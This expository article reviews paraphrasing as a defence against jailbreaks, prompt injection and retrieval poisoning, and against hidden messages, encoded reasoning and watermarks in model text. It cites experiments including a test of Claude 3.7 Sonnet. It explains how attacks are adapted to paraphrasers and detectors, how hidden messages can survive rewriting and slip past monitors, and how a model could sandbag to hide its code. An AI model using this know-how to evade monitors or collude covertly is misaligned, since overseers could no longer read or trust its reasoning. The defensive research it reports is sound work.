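*P = Σ (N choose t) · αᵗ · (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed from t = N/2 to N*

With ten copies, an *α* of 80% gives a success rate of 99.4%. But if *α* is only 30%, voting lowers the defence's success rate to 15%, compared with 30% for a single edited copy. Voting therefore helps against attacks that editing usually breaks, but weakens the defence against attacks that survive most edits. It also requires a judge that can recognize a jailbreak, and a defender with an accurate judge could instead withhold every answer it flags.

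The fourth method defends against prompt injection. A filter model reads an email or web page, deletes any instructions aimed at an AI, and passes on the rest. This assumes that the filter can tell planted instructions from legitimate content, such as a colleague's request to reply by Friday, and that it can read planted instructions without obeying them.

### Exact characters and meaning

Suppose a library's chatbot is instructed not to reveal how a mystery novel ends. One user discovers that adding a nonsense string after the question makes the chatbot reveal the ending. A paraphraser would probably drop the string, since it has no meaning to restate, and the chatbot would refuse again. Another user claims to need the ending for the answer key to a school quiz. A faithful paraphrase has to include that claim, so the excuse reaches the chatbot in different words and may work just as well.

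GCG's suffixes resemble the nonsense string. Jain and colleagues measured how often small language models complied with harmful requests, with and without a suffix:

| Model | Suffix, no defence | Suffix, after paraphrasing | Suffix, after retokenization | No suffix, no defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 79% | 5% | 52% | 5–6% |
| Guanaco | 95–96% | 33% | 52% | 31% |
| Alpaca | 96% | 88% | not tested | 95% |
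| Falcon | 70% | not tested | 78% | 78% |

Paraphrasing removed nearly all of the suffix's effect on Vicuna and Guanaco, but it left the harmful request in place. Alpaca complied with 95% of harmful requests even without a suffix, so removing the suffix could hardly help. Retokenization reduced the suffix's effect less, and it raised Vicuna's compliance with plain harmful requests from 6% to 11%. Jain and colleagues suspect that safety training teaches models to refuse requests split into tokens in the usual way, and that the refusals carry over poorly to unusual splits.

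SmoothLLM did better against GCG. With more than six copies of the prompt and random character replacements, it cut the attack success rate from 98% to below 1% on Vicuna and from 51% to below 1% on Llama 2. It was less effective against PAIR, an attack in which one language model keeps rewriting a request in ordinary language until another complies. SmoothLLM only halved PAIR's success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4, though it reduced the rate by a factor of 29 on GPT-3.5. So some attacks in plain language depend on the details of their wording as well as their meaning.

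More recent results show a wider gap. In *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack*, Xiu, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that paraphrasing and SmoothLLM held four older attacks on Llama 3 to success rates between 1% and 12%, while a new attack that relies on the prompt's meaning still succeeded at least 98% of the time. The comparison may exaggerate the difference, since they describe only the new attack as adapting to the defences.

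Classifiers have the same problem. Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025), in *From Insight to Exploit*, used language models to reword spam, hate speech, toxic comments and false news claims until GPT-4o or Llama 3 misclassified them. They then paraphrased the successful examples and ran the classifier again. Paraphrasing corrected between 14% and 40% of the verdicts on spam, but no more than 10% on the other kinds of text. However, when they read the reworded hate speech and toxic comments, they found that many had become milder, so passing them may sometimes have been correct.

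### Attacks prepared for the rewriter

An attacker who knows about the paraphraser can try to control what it writes. Jain and colleagues described an attack that first finds a suffix that jailbreaks the protected model, then searches for an input that makes the paraphraser output that suffix. They used a small version of Llama 2 as the paraphraser and got it to reproduce all ten tokens of a chosen suffix.

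This shows that the attack is possible, but not how often it would succeed. The attacker also needed the paraphraser's parameters, which a company can keep secret. Jain and colleagues left open whether an input prepared on one paraphraser would work on another. They also warned that their defences might look strong only because programs for optimizing text were still weak. GCG, one such program, needed 513,000 model evaluations for one attack, about 100,000 to 1 million times as much computation as a typical attack on an image classifier.

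Their adaptive test of retokenization was less informative about the strength of the defence, because the adaptive attack did worse than the static one. They built suffixes from single characters separated by spaces, which left the random splitting little to break up. But they optimized these suffixes without the splitting in place, which produced a weak attack. With retokenization on, it succeeded 11% of the time on Vicuna, compared with 52% for the original suffixes.

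SmoothLLM's random edits have no usable gradient, a problem also found in image defences. Robey and colleagues therefore optimized suffixes against a similar system that does have one, then tried them on SmoothLLM. These suffixes did no better than ones written for an undefended model. This is weak evidence of robustness, since Athalye and colleagues had found that image attacks often failed when they were optimized only against a stand-in for the defence. A stronger test would have run SmoothLLM itself during the search, which would have taken much more compute.

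The most thorough of these adaptive tests involves document search. Many AI systems search a collection of documents before answering a question. An embedding model converts the question and each document into a list of numbers that roughly represents its meaning, and the system gives the language model the documents closest to the question. Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, planted a document containing malicious instructions and optimized a short string of words in it so that a search for a particular question would find it. They needed only query access to the embedding model.

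Paraphrasing the question before the search usually failed to stop the attack, which suggests that the string matches more than one phrasing. Chang, Bao and colleagues generated five paraphrases of each question and counted how often the planted document appeared in the top five results. The rate fell by less than 10% in most of the 11 collections and stayed above 90% in eight. The main exception was TREC-COVID, a collection of coronavirus research, where the rate fell to about 44%.

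They then optimized the string against the average of several paraphrases and tested it on others. This restored the attack in every collection. In MSMARCO, a collection of 8.8 million passages, the search found the planted document for 69.8% of questions without a defence and 67.9% with paraphrasing. After the attacker adapted to the paraphrasing, the figure rose to 79.1%, higher than with no defence. The method resembles Expectation over Transformation, with paraphrases as the random changes.

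These strings come from an optimizer, as GCG's suffixes do, but they survive rewording because the search compares meanings. An attack string can therefore look odd without depending on its exact characters. In a separate test, AI agents searching a user's email often reworded the user's question on their own initiative, sometimes heavily, but still retrieved the planted email at least 98% of the time.

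For such an attack to work, the agent has to retrieve the planted instructions and then follow them. When the planted email contained a request to run a piece of code, a single GPT-4o agent ran it in at most 4% of trials, compared with 72% to 80% for a team of GPT-4o agents. The difference may be because the agent running the code received only a request from a teammate.

Chang, Bao and colleagues also tried masking parts of the planted document. When they masked ten random tokens in a test on a collection of financial questions and answers, the search still found the document every time. Masking the attacker's tokens reduced retrieval, but a defender would have to know which tokens those were. The most common word in the optimized strings for that collection was "business". A filter that deletes only text phrased as an order to an AI would probably leave such words in place, although it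 might still remove the malicious instructions that follow them.

### A detector that withstood paraphrasing

A defence can also work when the attacker does the paraphrasing. *GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that first compares each prompt with about 2,400 known jailbreaks and blocks close matches. It then checks the rest against summaries of attack strategies from 30 research papers. If a prompt passes both checks, another agent examines the model's answer. The system detected 94% of jailbreaks aimed at ChatGLM3-6B, a small language model, and wrongly flagged 1.6% of harmless prompts.

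In the adaptive test, the attacker started with 1,440 jailbreaks and used GPT-4o-mini to replace words with synonyms for up to 20 rounds. After each round, the attacker saw a score for how closely the prompt resembled known jailbreaks, and stopped once it fell below the detector's threshold. This got 16.1% of the prompts past the first check but only 3.3% past the second, and 1.4% made the model produce harmful output. Without paraphrasing, 6.9% had passed both checks and 4.9% had produced harmful output.

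Paraphrasing seems to have damaged the jailbreaks as well as disguising them. But the attacker optimized against only one part of the detector, and could not restructure a prompt, target the check based on attack strategies, or use the final verdict or the model's answer to guide the next change. A real attacker would also keep the original wording whenever it worked. Choosing the better version of each prompt would give a success rate between 4.9% and 6.3%, so the 1.4% understates what even this limited attacker could achieve.

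Chang, Chu and colleagues also added five standard prompt injections to the jailbreaks to try to make the detector answer "uncertain". None did so reliably, but the most effective one lowered the detection rate at the input stage from 93% to 86%, doubling the share of missed jailbreaks. They attribute the drop to the extra text making the prompts look less like known attacks. The injections were fixed, so the test doesn't show how the detector would perform against injections optimized for it.

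### When the rewriter makes mistakes

A paraphraser is a language model with its own safety training, and it can misunderstand the prompt. It has to restate the prompt, even though most prompts are phrased as instructions to follow. In Jain and colleagues' tests, ChatGPT occasionally answered a harmless request instead of paraphrasing it. Vicuna, the protected model, then received the answer as if the user had written it and thanked the user for the information.

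ChatGPT also refused to paraphrase some harmful prompts and wrote an apology instead. This helped in Jain and colleagues' in-line setup because the protected model received the apology instead of the request, which explains why Alpaca's compliance fell slightly below its rate for plain requests. If only the monitor received the paraphrase, the same refusal would be dangerous, because the monitor would read a harmless apology while the model acted on the original request. Engineers could avoid this by treating a refusal to paraphrase as a warning.

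When Sultana and colleagues used GPT-4o to paraphrase text, with instructions recommended in an earlier study, it consistently returned the same unrelated sentence: "You have been trained on information available until October 2023." They fixed this by putting the paraphrasing instruction in the system prompt, which sets the model's task, and the text in the user message. If they hadn't noticed, the classifier would have judged that same harmless sentence whatever the original text contained.

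A fluent paraphrase can also contain errors that are harder to notice. Sultana and colleagues found that the paraphraser often softened hateful and toxic messages because it had been trained to avoid such language. This removed some of the evidence the classifier needed, although they had hoped paraphrasing would reveal hidden hostility. The result might be acceptable if a website published the softened version, but if it published the original because the classifier had approved the paraphrase, the paraphraser would have helped a hateful message get through.

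The wording of the instructions also matters for injection filters. Sultana and colleagues first used a detection prompt from earlier work, which wrongly flagged between 35% and 92% of the injection-free texts in their four sensitive datasets. The prompt told the model to judge whether a text was safe to send to a powerful chatbot, so the model also flagged spam and hate speech that contained no injection. When they asked only whether the text contained an injection, the model caught every injection in the test with no false alarms. Paraphrasing the same kind of injected text restored the correct verdict in 0% to 89% of cases, depending on the model and dataset. Detecting these injections was therefore easier than neutralizing them by paraphrase, but the injections were conspicuous, and nobody had adapted them to evade the detector.

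### The cost to ordinary users

Rewriting changes harmless prompts as well as attacks. A user who asks a model to proofread a paragraph gets little help if the paraphraser has already corrected the mistakes. Jain and colleagues measured the effect on AlpacaEval, a set of ordinary requests, and found that paraphrasing lowered answer quality by about 10% for Vicuna and Alpaca and 15% for Guanaco. The researchers expected a larger loss for prompts that include worked examples, which a paraphraser may garble. Retokenization lowered Vicuna's score from 54% to 48% and Guanaco's from 53% to 49%.

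SmoothLLM has a similar drawback. When it randomly changed 5% of the characters in each of 20 copies of a prompt, Llama 2's accuracy on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 77% to 70%, and Vicuna's from 77% to 72%. Changing more characters lowered accuracy further, and each copy requires another run of the model. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) proposes replacing the random edits with transformations that preserve meaning. This should reduce accuracy less on ordinary prompts, but it may also leave intact any attack that works through the prompt's meaning.

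Robey and colleagues avoided the loss of quality on an instruction-following test by using the edited copies only to judge whether the prompt is safe. The model then answers the original prompt. They report similar protection against GCG and PAIR. However, this makes editing a monitor-side stage, which could create a semantic gap. If an attack works only in its exact original form, every edited copy may look harmless, and the model would then receive the working version.

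Rewriting only suspicious prompts reduces the average loss of quality. Jain and colleagues suggest selecting these prompts with a perplexity filter, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. Their stricter filter caught nearly all of GCG's suffixes and flagged about 9% of ordinary prompts. If paraphrasing lowers the quality of the flagged prompts by 10% to 15%, the average loss across all prompts is about 1%. But the filter would rarely send natural-sounding attacks to the paraphraser. In Sultana and colleagues' tests, a perplexity filter set to flag 1% of ordinary texts missed at least 77% of the reworded messages in every dataset.

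## Paraphrasing to remove hidden messages

A model's output may contain a message for someone other than its apparent reader. Two AI agents could coordinate through ordinary-looking status reports, or a model could use encoded reasoning, in which its reasoning text carries information that is useful to the model but not revealed by the text's ordinary meaning. A monitor may miss both. Paraphrasing may destroy such a message even if nobody has found it.

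### A warden who rewrites the mail

*On The Limits of Steganography* (Anderson and Petitcolas, 1998) traces the scientific study of hidden messages to the prisoners' problem, which the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons posed in 1983 and published in 1984. Two prisoners, Alice and Bob, want to plan an escape, but all their letters pass through a warden. If the warden finds an encrypted letter, both go into solitary confinement, so they have to hide the plan in letters that look innocent. The warden may know their general method but not the secret key they share.

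Simmons had nuclear treaties in mind. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted to place sensors in each other's facilities to report, for example, the number of missiles but not their locations. Each side had to make sure that the other's sensors couldn't also transmit the locations, hidden in the permitted reports.

A passive warden only reads the letters and decides whether to stop them, while an active warden alters every letter in transit, whether or not it looks suspicious. Wartime and postal censors did this by deleting the X's from lovers' letters, moving the hands of watches in shipments and rewording telegrams. One censor changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased", and the recipient wired back, "is father dead or deceased?", evidently because the exact word mattered.

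An active warden has to replace the original message with the paraphrase. If Bob gets Alice's original letter and only the warden reads the paraphrase, the hidden message arrives intact. So an agent that receives another agent's report must get only the paraphrase, and a model suspected of encoded reasoning must continue from a paraphrase of its own notes. But paraphrasing destroys the evidence that someone tried to hide a message, which is a good reason to store the originals.

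### Why model reasoning has no innocent reference

A passive warden needs a way to tell altered letters from innocent ones. Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, treats this as a statistical test. Let *P_C* be the distribution of innocent letters and *P_S* the distribution of letters with hidden messages. Cachin measures the difference between them by their relative entropy:

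*D(P_C‖P_S) = Σ P_C(x) · log₂(P_C(x) / P_S(x))*

The sum runs over all possible letters *x*. If *D* is zero, the two distributions are identical and the warden can only guess. If *D* is small, the warden can do only slightly better. A warden who never accuses an innocent writer must miss at least a fraction 2⁻ᴰ of the altered letters, which is about 93% when *D* is 0.1. A later version of the definition requires only that no efficient algorithm can tell the two kinds of letter apart.

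Both versions depend on an accurate description of innocent messages. Cachin gives the example of a message encrypted with a one-time pad, which looks like random bits. It is perfectly hidden if innocent messages are also random bits, but no warden would let prisoners exchange random bits.

Nobody has a description of what innocent reasoning looks like for a model. Anwar and colleagues point out that trying to produce one is circular, because researchers would first need to know which samples were innocent. Reasoning also differs so much between models and training methods that samples from one model may be a poor standard for another. Odd wording is not a reliable sign of a hidden message. Anwar and colleagues reproduce a strangely worded passage of reasoning from OpenAI's o3 and say it is unclear whether the wording is harmless or an attempt at encoding. A well-hidden message may also look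 completely normal.

An active warden avoids this problem by rewriting everything, but still has to know how much of a hidden message remains afterward.

### How much survives a rewrite

Suppose a text contains 1,000 independent two-way wording choices, such as "big" or "large", and Alice uses each one to send a bit. A paraphraser leaves 20% of the choices alone and makes the other 80% at random. Half of the random choices happen to match Alice's, so each bit flips with probability 0.4. If Bob doesn't know which choices the paraphraser left alone, the most information that can get through per choice is

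*C = 1 − H(p), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)*

Here *p* is the probability of a flip. For *p* = 0.4, *H* is about 0.971, so about 0.029 bits survive per choice, or 29 bits in the whole text. To use this capacity, Alice needs an error-correcting code, which spreads each bit of the message over many wording choices. A practical code for a text this short would carry somewhat less than 29 bits.

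The paraphraser has removed 97% of the capacity, but 29 bits are enough to pick one of about 537 million prearranged messages. If Alice only wants to send "yes" or "no", she can repeat the same bit in all 1,000 choices and Bob can take a majority vote. The chance that he gets the wrong answer is less than one in a billion.

The capacity depends on how much the paraphraser leaves alone and on whether anyone can predict what that will be:

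| Choices left alone | Flip probability | Capacity if nobody knows which | Capacity if Alice or Bob knows which |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 1,000 bits | 1,000 bits |
| 50% | 0.25 | 189 bits | 500 bits |
| 20% | 0.4 | 29 bits | 200 bits |
| 10% | 0.45 | 7 bits | 100 bits |
| 0% | 0.5 | 0 bits | 0 bits |

When the share of choices that a paraphraser leaves alone is small and unpredictable, halving it cuts the capacity to about a quarter. A second paraphraser that independently left 20% of the choices alone would reduce that share to 4% and the capacity to about one bit. But if both paraphrasers leave the same words alone, such as technical terms, the second pass removes nothing more. Alice could also put her message only in those words, which would raise the capacity from 29 bits to 200.

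*Stability-Aware Feature Design for Robust Watermark Detection in Machine-Generated Text* (2026) reports that paraphrasing heavily edits some regions of a text and leaves strong traces of the original wording in others. If so, a paraphraser's average rate of change is a poor guide to what a sender who has studied how it edits could get past it.

A paraphraser leaves no capacity for hidden messages if it fully randomizes its choices or always chooses the same option. Anderson and Petitcolas explain that in pictures and sound, the parts of a file that can safely hold hidden data are redundant, so an efficient compression program may remove them. A paraphraser that expressed each meaning in one standard way would remove this redundancy from text.

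### When the content carries the message

Even this ideal paraphraser would have a limit. Split a message into its content *c* and its wording *w*, and suppose the paraphraser discards *w* and writes new wording *w′* based only on *c*. If *E* is the hidden message, then

*I(E; c, w′) = I(E; c)*

The new wording reveals nothing about *E* beyond what the content already does. But if Alice hid the message in the content, all of it survives, and the paraphraser can't remove it without changing the text's meaning.

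For the formula to be useful, someone has to decide what counts as content, which is hard for the order of a list. Ten items can appear in 3,628,800 different orders, so their order can carry almost 22 bits. The paraphraser can alphabetize a packing list and remove all 22 bits without losing anything the reader needs, but it has to keep the steps of a recipe in order. A doctor listing possible diagnoses may put the most likely first without saying so, and alphabetizing that list would remove information the reader needs. The paraphraser can't always identify the kind of list from the text.

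A message hidden in the choice of which true facts to mention is even harder to remove. Suppose an agent knows ten relevant facts about a failed software release and reports five of them. It can choose those five in 252 ways, enough to encode about 8 bits, even if every sentence is true and plainly worded. A faithful paraphrase mentions the same five facts, so the message survives. The paraphraser can't add the other five because it doesn't know them, and dropping some makes the report worse. A fixed form with fields for all ten facts would remove the choice, but someone would have to know in advance which facts matter, and the reader would lose the agent's judgement about what is important.

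In experiments from 2026, including those in *Conceptual Steganography*, some hidden communication survived ordinary paraphrasing. Rewriters that targeted the specific channel worked better, in one case raising the receiver's error rate about tenfold.

More aggressive rewriting can also damage legitimate content. Anwar and colleagues compared a mild paraphraser with one instructed to change formatting, word choice and sentence structure while keeping the meaning. They used both on summaries of loan applications and had a language model check 600 summaries against their paraphrases. It judged that the mild paraphraser had preserved the content in 97% of cases and the aggressive one in 84%. Some errors were serious. The aggressive paraphraser turned annual expenses of $18,742 into monthly expenses of the same amount, and 12 years into "a decade and a half".

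Aggressive paraphrasing also shifted predictions towards accepting loan applications. Anwar and colleagues gave 2,000 summaries with no hidden messages to a model trained to predict the loan decision. After aggressive paraphrasing, its accuracy on applications that should be accepted rose from 71% to 74%, but its accuracy on those that should be rejected fell from 67% to 59%. The paraphraser had replaced exact figures with vaguer language, and the reasons for rejecting an applicant were often in the figures. Paraphrasing could also remove details that a safety monitor needs, such as an address or an amount.

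### Watermarks as a test case

The best measurements of how paraphrasing affects hidden messages come from research on watermarks. A watermark's message is very simple, usually just "this model wrote this", and the detector is built to find that exact signal.

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models*, study a common design. Before the model chooses each token, a secret function of the preceding tokens marks part of the vocabulary as "green", and the software makes the green tokens slightly more likely. The detector later recomputes the green lists and counts the green tokens. If a text has *T* tokens, of which *g* are green, and unmarked text would contain a share *γ*, the detector's score is

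*z = (g − γT) / √(γ(1 − γ)T)*

A high score means that the text has more green tokens than chance would explain. Paraphrasing replaces many of them with tokens that are green only by chance, but it usually keeps some phrases from the original. Let *ε* be the relative excess of green tokens that remains, so that *g = γT(1 + ε)*. The detector then needs about

*T = z²(1 − γ) / (γε²)*

tokens to reach a given score. With *γ* = 0.25 and a required score of 4, which unmarked text reaches by chance about once in 30,000 times, the formula gives these lengths:

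| Green tokens in the text | Remaining excess *ε* | Tokens needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 48 |
| 35% | 0.4 | 300 |
| 30% | 0.2 | 1,200 |
| 27.5% | 0.1 | 4,800 |
| 25% | 0 | No length is enough |

Halving the excess quadruples the length needed, for the same reason that halving the surviving share of Alice's choices cuts her capacity to a quarter. Short texts are therefore much easier to clean than long ones.

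Kirchenbauer and colleagues found that after GPT-3.5 or a specialized paraphrasing model had rewritten watermarked text, it still outscored unmarked text in more than 85% of random pairs at about 200 tokens, and in more than 90% at 600. When volunteers rewrote texts by hand to remove the watermark, the detector needed about 800 tokens on average to find it with a false positive rate of one in 100,000. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) reported that after five rounds of paraphrasing, the detection rate for texts of about 300 tokens fell below 20%, with a slight loss of quality, and the detector did about as well as guessing on texts of 50 or 100 tokens.

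Watermarks did worse in more recent tests, which seems to favor sanitization. *Robust Text Watermarking for Large Language Models via Dual Semantic Embeddings* (2026) tested Google's SynthID watermark at a false positive rate of 1%. Detection fell from 99.9% to 35.1% after paraphrasing and to 1.6%, close to chance, after translation into German. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) reports detection rates of 34.9% and 57.0% on two models after a single paraphrase, and *VOW* (2026) found that none of the schemes it evaluated remained reliably detectable.

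Tamim and Khan (2026), in *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness*, report that paraphrasing removed 98% to 100% of the watermarks it was tried on. But their detectors found the watermark in only 20 of 90 texts before paraphrasing, so the signals were already weak. They also cite WaterPark, a larger 2025 study in which one pass through ChatGPT brought detection below 30% for all ten methods tested.

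A paraphraser works much better when it is designed to remove a specific kind of hidden message. In *LLM Watermark Evasion via Bias Inversion* (2025), ordinary paraphrasing by GPT-4o-mini defeated the watermark detector in 49.6% of cases on average, while a rewriter designed to remove watermarks did so in 99.5%. The ordinary paraphraser scored highest for preserving meaning, apparently because it changed so little. *Vaporizer* (2026) found that successful removal always did some damage to meaning, readability or grammar, although it tested only 100 prompts.

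Defenders should be careful about applying these figures to hidden messages. A watermark that a detector misses may still be partly intact, because the detector has to keep its false positive rate low and might have needed a longer text to gather enough evidence. Watermark designers also choose one scheme for all of a model's output and don't tune it to a particular paraphraser, whereas a model that knew which paraphraser it faced could hide its message in features that the paraphraser leaves unchanged.

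Watermark designers are also moving towards putting signals in a text's meaning. *SemField* (2026) tests its watermark against rewriting that destroys all sentence structure and aims to preserve only the document's overall meaning. Progress on such watermarks would help to identify AI-written text, but it would also show that text can carry signals that paraphrasing can't remove.

### Can every watermark be removed?

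A watermark is strong if an attacker with limited computing power cannot erase it without making the text significantly worse. *Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) proves that, under two assumptions, no watermark can be strong. The proof describes a general removal method that needs neither the secret key nor knowledge of which scheme the text uses.

The method is a random walk through possible answers to the same prompt. At each step, the attacker makes a small change, for example by having a weak language model replace a few consecutive words. The attacker keeps the new version if it is at least as good an answer as the original, and otherwise discards it and tries again. Watermarked texts have to be a small share of all good answers, or the detector would raise too many false alarms. A walk that goes far enough will therefore almost certainly end at a good answer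 without a watermark.

Zhang and colleagues assume that the attacker has a quality oracle, which checks whether an answer is as good as the original. They argue that a model that can write good answers should also be able to recognize them. They also assume a perturbation oracle, which makes random changes that have a reasonable chance of preserving quality. These changes must "mix" efficiently, meaning that after a feasible number of steps the result no longer depends on the starting text.

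In experiments with Llama 2, the walk lowered the average detection scores of three watermarks from 3.5–8.2 to 0.7–1.6, below the usual threshold for statistical significance. GPT-4's comparisons favored the original texts only slightly.

Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025), in *Sandcastles in the Storm*, tested both assumptions and found that neither held well in practice. To measure mixing, they took two answers to the same prompt, ran the walk from one, and asked a language model which answer the result had come from. If the walk had mixed, the model could only have guessed, but Llama 3.1 was right in 98.8% of 4,555 tests, and stronger models solved the rest. This was still true after 1,000 single-word changes or 100 rewrites of the whole document.

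The best automated judge of quality scored only 77% against human judgements, and its mistakes added up over a long walk. Walks guided by an automated judge removed the watermark 26% of the time, but this fell to 10% when people checked whether the quality had survived. That is much lower than the removal rates for simple paraphrasing in the 2026 studies, but those studies used different watermarks and mostly relied on automated similarity measures, which may miss a loss of quality that a person would notice.

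The theorem is of limited use to an active warden because the walk it describes preserves a text's quality but not its meaning. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a watermarked essay, which the attacker may replace with a different essay that would get the same grade. That may suit a student who wants to cheat, but a company that sanitizes an agent's report on a failed software release needs to keep what the report says. The warden therefore has to stop the walk while the content is still recognizable, and any message hidden in that content survives.

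The mixing test measures this limit directly. Which of two answers a text came from is one bit of information, and that bit survived 100 rewrites of the whole document. Harel-Canada and colleagues count this against the attacker because the result of the walk still depended on its starting point. A sender who could choose between the two answers could have reliably transmitted that bit.

### The steganographic gap

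Watermark researchers can check whether a watermark survived paraphrasing because they know what they hid. A company that suspects encoded reasoning doesn't know what to look for, and it has no text known to be free of hidden messages for comparison. Anwar and colleagues address this by comparing readers who can decode the text with readers who can't.

The two readers are a receiver, which may know the code, and a sentinel, a trusted model of similar ability that doesn't. When a model may be encoding its own reasoning, the model itself is the receiver. Both get a task *X* with a known correct answer *Y*, first without the suspicious text *Z* and then with it. Let *U* be the best success rate that a reader can achieve. The usable information that each gains from *Z* is

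*I_rec = U_rec(Y | X, Z) − U_rec(Y | X)*

*I_sen = U_sen(Y | X, Z) − U_sen(Y | X)*

The steganographic gap is the difference between them, and dividing by the receiver's gain gives a normalized version:

*Δ = I_rec − I_sen*

*Δ̃ = Δ / I_rec = 1 − I_sen / I_rec*

In one experiment, Anwar and colleagues used a small model they had trained to write its reasoning in private code words. The task was to work out whether a coin showed heads or tails after a series of flips. The reasoning raised the accuracy of the model itself, the receiver, by 52 percentage points, but raised the accuracy of a sentinel that didn't know the code words by only about 4. The normalized gap was 0.92, meaning the sentinel gained less than a tenth as much as the receiver. When the same model was both receiver and sentinel, the gap was about zero.

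An auditor can measure the gap without a description of innocent reasoning, and the gap can be positive even if the text is statistically indistinguishable from innocent text. Its size depends on how much the hidden information helps with the task, so one bit that settles an important decision may produce a large gap, while a long message that doesn't help produces none. Measuring the gap therefore won't detect watermarks, or any hidden message that is irrelevant to the task the auditor chose or that the receiver will use only later.

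A positive gap isn't proof of a hidden message, because the sentinel may just be worse at using the text. In another experiment, Anwar and colleagues gave GPT-5 encoded reasoning. It often returned an empty answer, and the normalized gap reached 1, the maximum. GPT-4.1, an older model, could read much of the same material, and its gap was only 0.2. GPT-5's gap seems to have reflected its tendency not to answer more than the strength of the code. A receiver that knows about the test could also hide a real message by deliberately doing badly, which would make the gap disappear. Comparing several sentinels helps with the first problem. To make deliberate underperformance harder, Anwar and colleagues suggest keeping the sentinel's identity secret, so that the receiver wouldn't know how badly it had to perform.

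### A paraphraser trained to close the gap

A paraphraser can close the gap by destroying the hidden information, which lowers *I_rec*, or by putting it into plain language, which raises *I_sen*. Anwar and colleagues trained a paraphraser to do the latter. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many outputs and training favours those that earn a higher reward. For each paraphrase, the main part of the reward was

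*r = −[(e_R − d_R) − (e_S − d_S)] − max(0, b_R − e_R)*

Each variable is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The receiver and the sentinel answer first without reasoning (*d_R* and *d_S*) and then with the paraphrased reasoning (*e_R* and *e_S*), and *b_R* records whether the receiver was right with the original reasoning. The bracket is the gap on a single example. The last term penalizes a paraphrase if the receiver gets the answer wrong with it but was right with the original reasoning. Without this penalty, the paraphraser could get a good reward by writing nonsense that helped neither reader.

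On the coin task, the trained paraphraser greatly increased what the sentinel could use, preserved what the receiver could use, and nearly eliminated the gap between them. A second paraphraser, trained with the penalty but without the reward for closing the gap, did not substantially help the sentinel. Preserving the receiver's performance was therefore not enough to make the reasoning readable, and the paraphraser also had to be rewarded for decoding it.

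Decoding also gives more choice about where to place the paraphraser. A paraphraser that scrambles hidden messages has to work in-line, but one that translates them into plain language can also be applied only to the monitor's copy, while the model continues with its original notes. The monitor can then see what the model was hiding, which scrambling would not reveal.

The coin task is a very easy test. The answer is always heads or tails, the code had only a few words, and the paraphraser's instructions mentioned that the reasoning might contain code words. Anwar and colleagues trained and tested the paraphraser on reasoning from the same model, so the result doesn't show whether it could decode a scheme it hadn't seen in training. A paraphraser could also earn the reward by stating the final answer plainly and leaving the rest unreadable, since this would help both readers equally and close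 the gap between them. The instructions prohibited adding information of its own, but the reward didn't check for this. This loophole may not matter much on a task with a one-word answer, but a monitor of a coding agent needs the agent's reasoning as well as its plan.

Outside the laboratory, the method needs tasks with known answers and a suspected model that tries its best on them during training. If the model deliberately gave wrong answers whenever the paraphraser exposed its code, the penalty would train the paraphraser to leave the code intact.

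## Training on paraphrased text as a test of what paraphrasing removes

An auditor can also look for hidden information by training models on the suspicious text. The auditor has another model paraphrase a large collection of texts, trains one copy of a model on the originals and a second copy on the paraphrases, and compares what the two copies learned. If the first copy learned something that the second did not, that information may have been in the wording. The auditor doesn't have to guess how the information is encoded or find a reader who doesn't know the code.

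### Claude's mathematical reasoning

In 2025, Fabien Roger used this design at Anthropic to look for encoded reasoning in an early checkpoint (a copy saved during training) of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. For example, a model trained by reinforcement learning to reach correct answers might learn to use numbered lists after one kind of intermediate result and bulleted lists after another, then rely on that difference later in its reasoning.

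Roger collected the reasoning behind 10,000 of the checkpoint's correct solutions to math problems and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet paraphrase it, following rules that standardized the style and choosing words partly at random. Roger then trained one copy of the base model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet before reinforcement learning, on the originals and another on the paraphrases. In 1,500 attempts at problems from MATH, a standard test, the two trained models had very similar accuracy. Four weaker base models did much worse overall, but training on the paraphrases instead of the originals made little difference for them too.

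Roger also tried paraphrasing each solution in separate chunks, which made the style less consistent. Accuracy was slightly lower, but the comparison is not exact because the chunked version skipped a filtering step. In the main experiment, Roger had discarded the roughly 10% of solutions whose length changed by more than a quarter.

Deleting words at random is a cruder way to break a fragile code. Roger tried this with one of the weaker base models. Deleting 5% of the words lowered accuracy slightly and deleting 20% lowered it much more, but accuracy fell no more with the originals than with the paraphrases. If the originals had contained a fragile code, their drop should have been larger. Roger still considers the result ambiguous, because it also shows that base models have trouble learning from damaged text.

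Reasoning might also help just because each token the model writes allows another round of computation. To check this, Roger trained the model to count from 1 to 3,000 before answering. It did poorly, as did a model that answered without reasoning, so the content of the reasoning mattered.

A more direct test would paraphrase the model's reasoning while it is still working. In a preliminary trial, this seemed to distract the model. Asking it to divide its reasoning into marked blocks, without any paraphrasing, lowered accuracy on MATH by 7%. A loss of accuracy could therefore come from the unfamiliar format. Training on the paraphrases first gives the model a chance to get used to them.

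### The seven-point bound

Roger roughly estimated that encoded reasoning contributes no more than about 7 percentage points to the model's accuracy. Let *G* be the difference in accuracy between the two trained models and *r* the share of the code's benefit that paraphrasing destroys. The full benefit is then

*E = G / r*

Roger would be very surprised if the paraphraser had broken less than 20% of the link between wording and reasoning. If *r* is at least 0.2, *E* is at most five times the measured difference, so a bound of 7 points implies a measured difference of about 1.4 points. Reasoning as a whole raised accuracy by more than 50 points, so Roger did not find 7 points alarming. A measured difference of 5 points in a future model would be very concerning, because the benefit could be as large as 25 points.

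The 20% is only a judgement based on reading the paraphrases. If the true figure were 5%, the same 1.4-point difference would be consistent with a benefit of 28 points. With only 1,500 attempts, that difference is also within sampling error, so the true difference could easily be twice as large.

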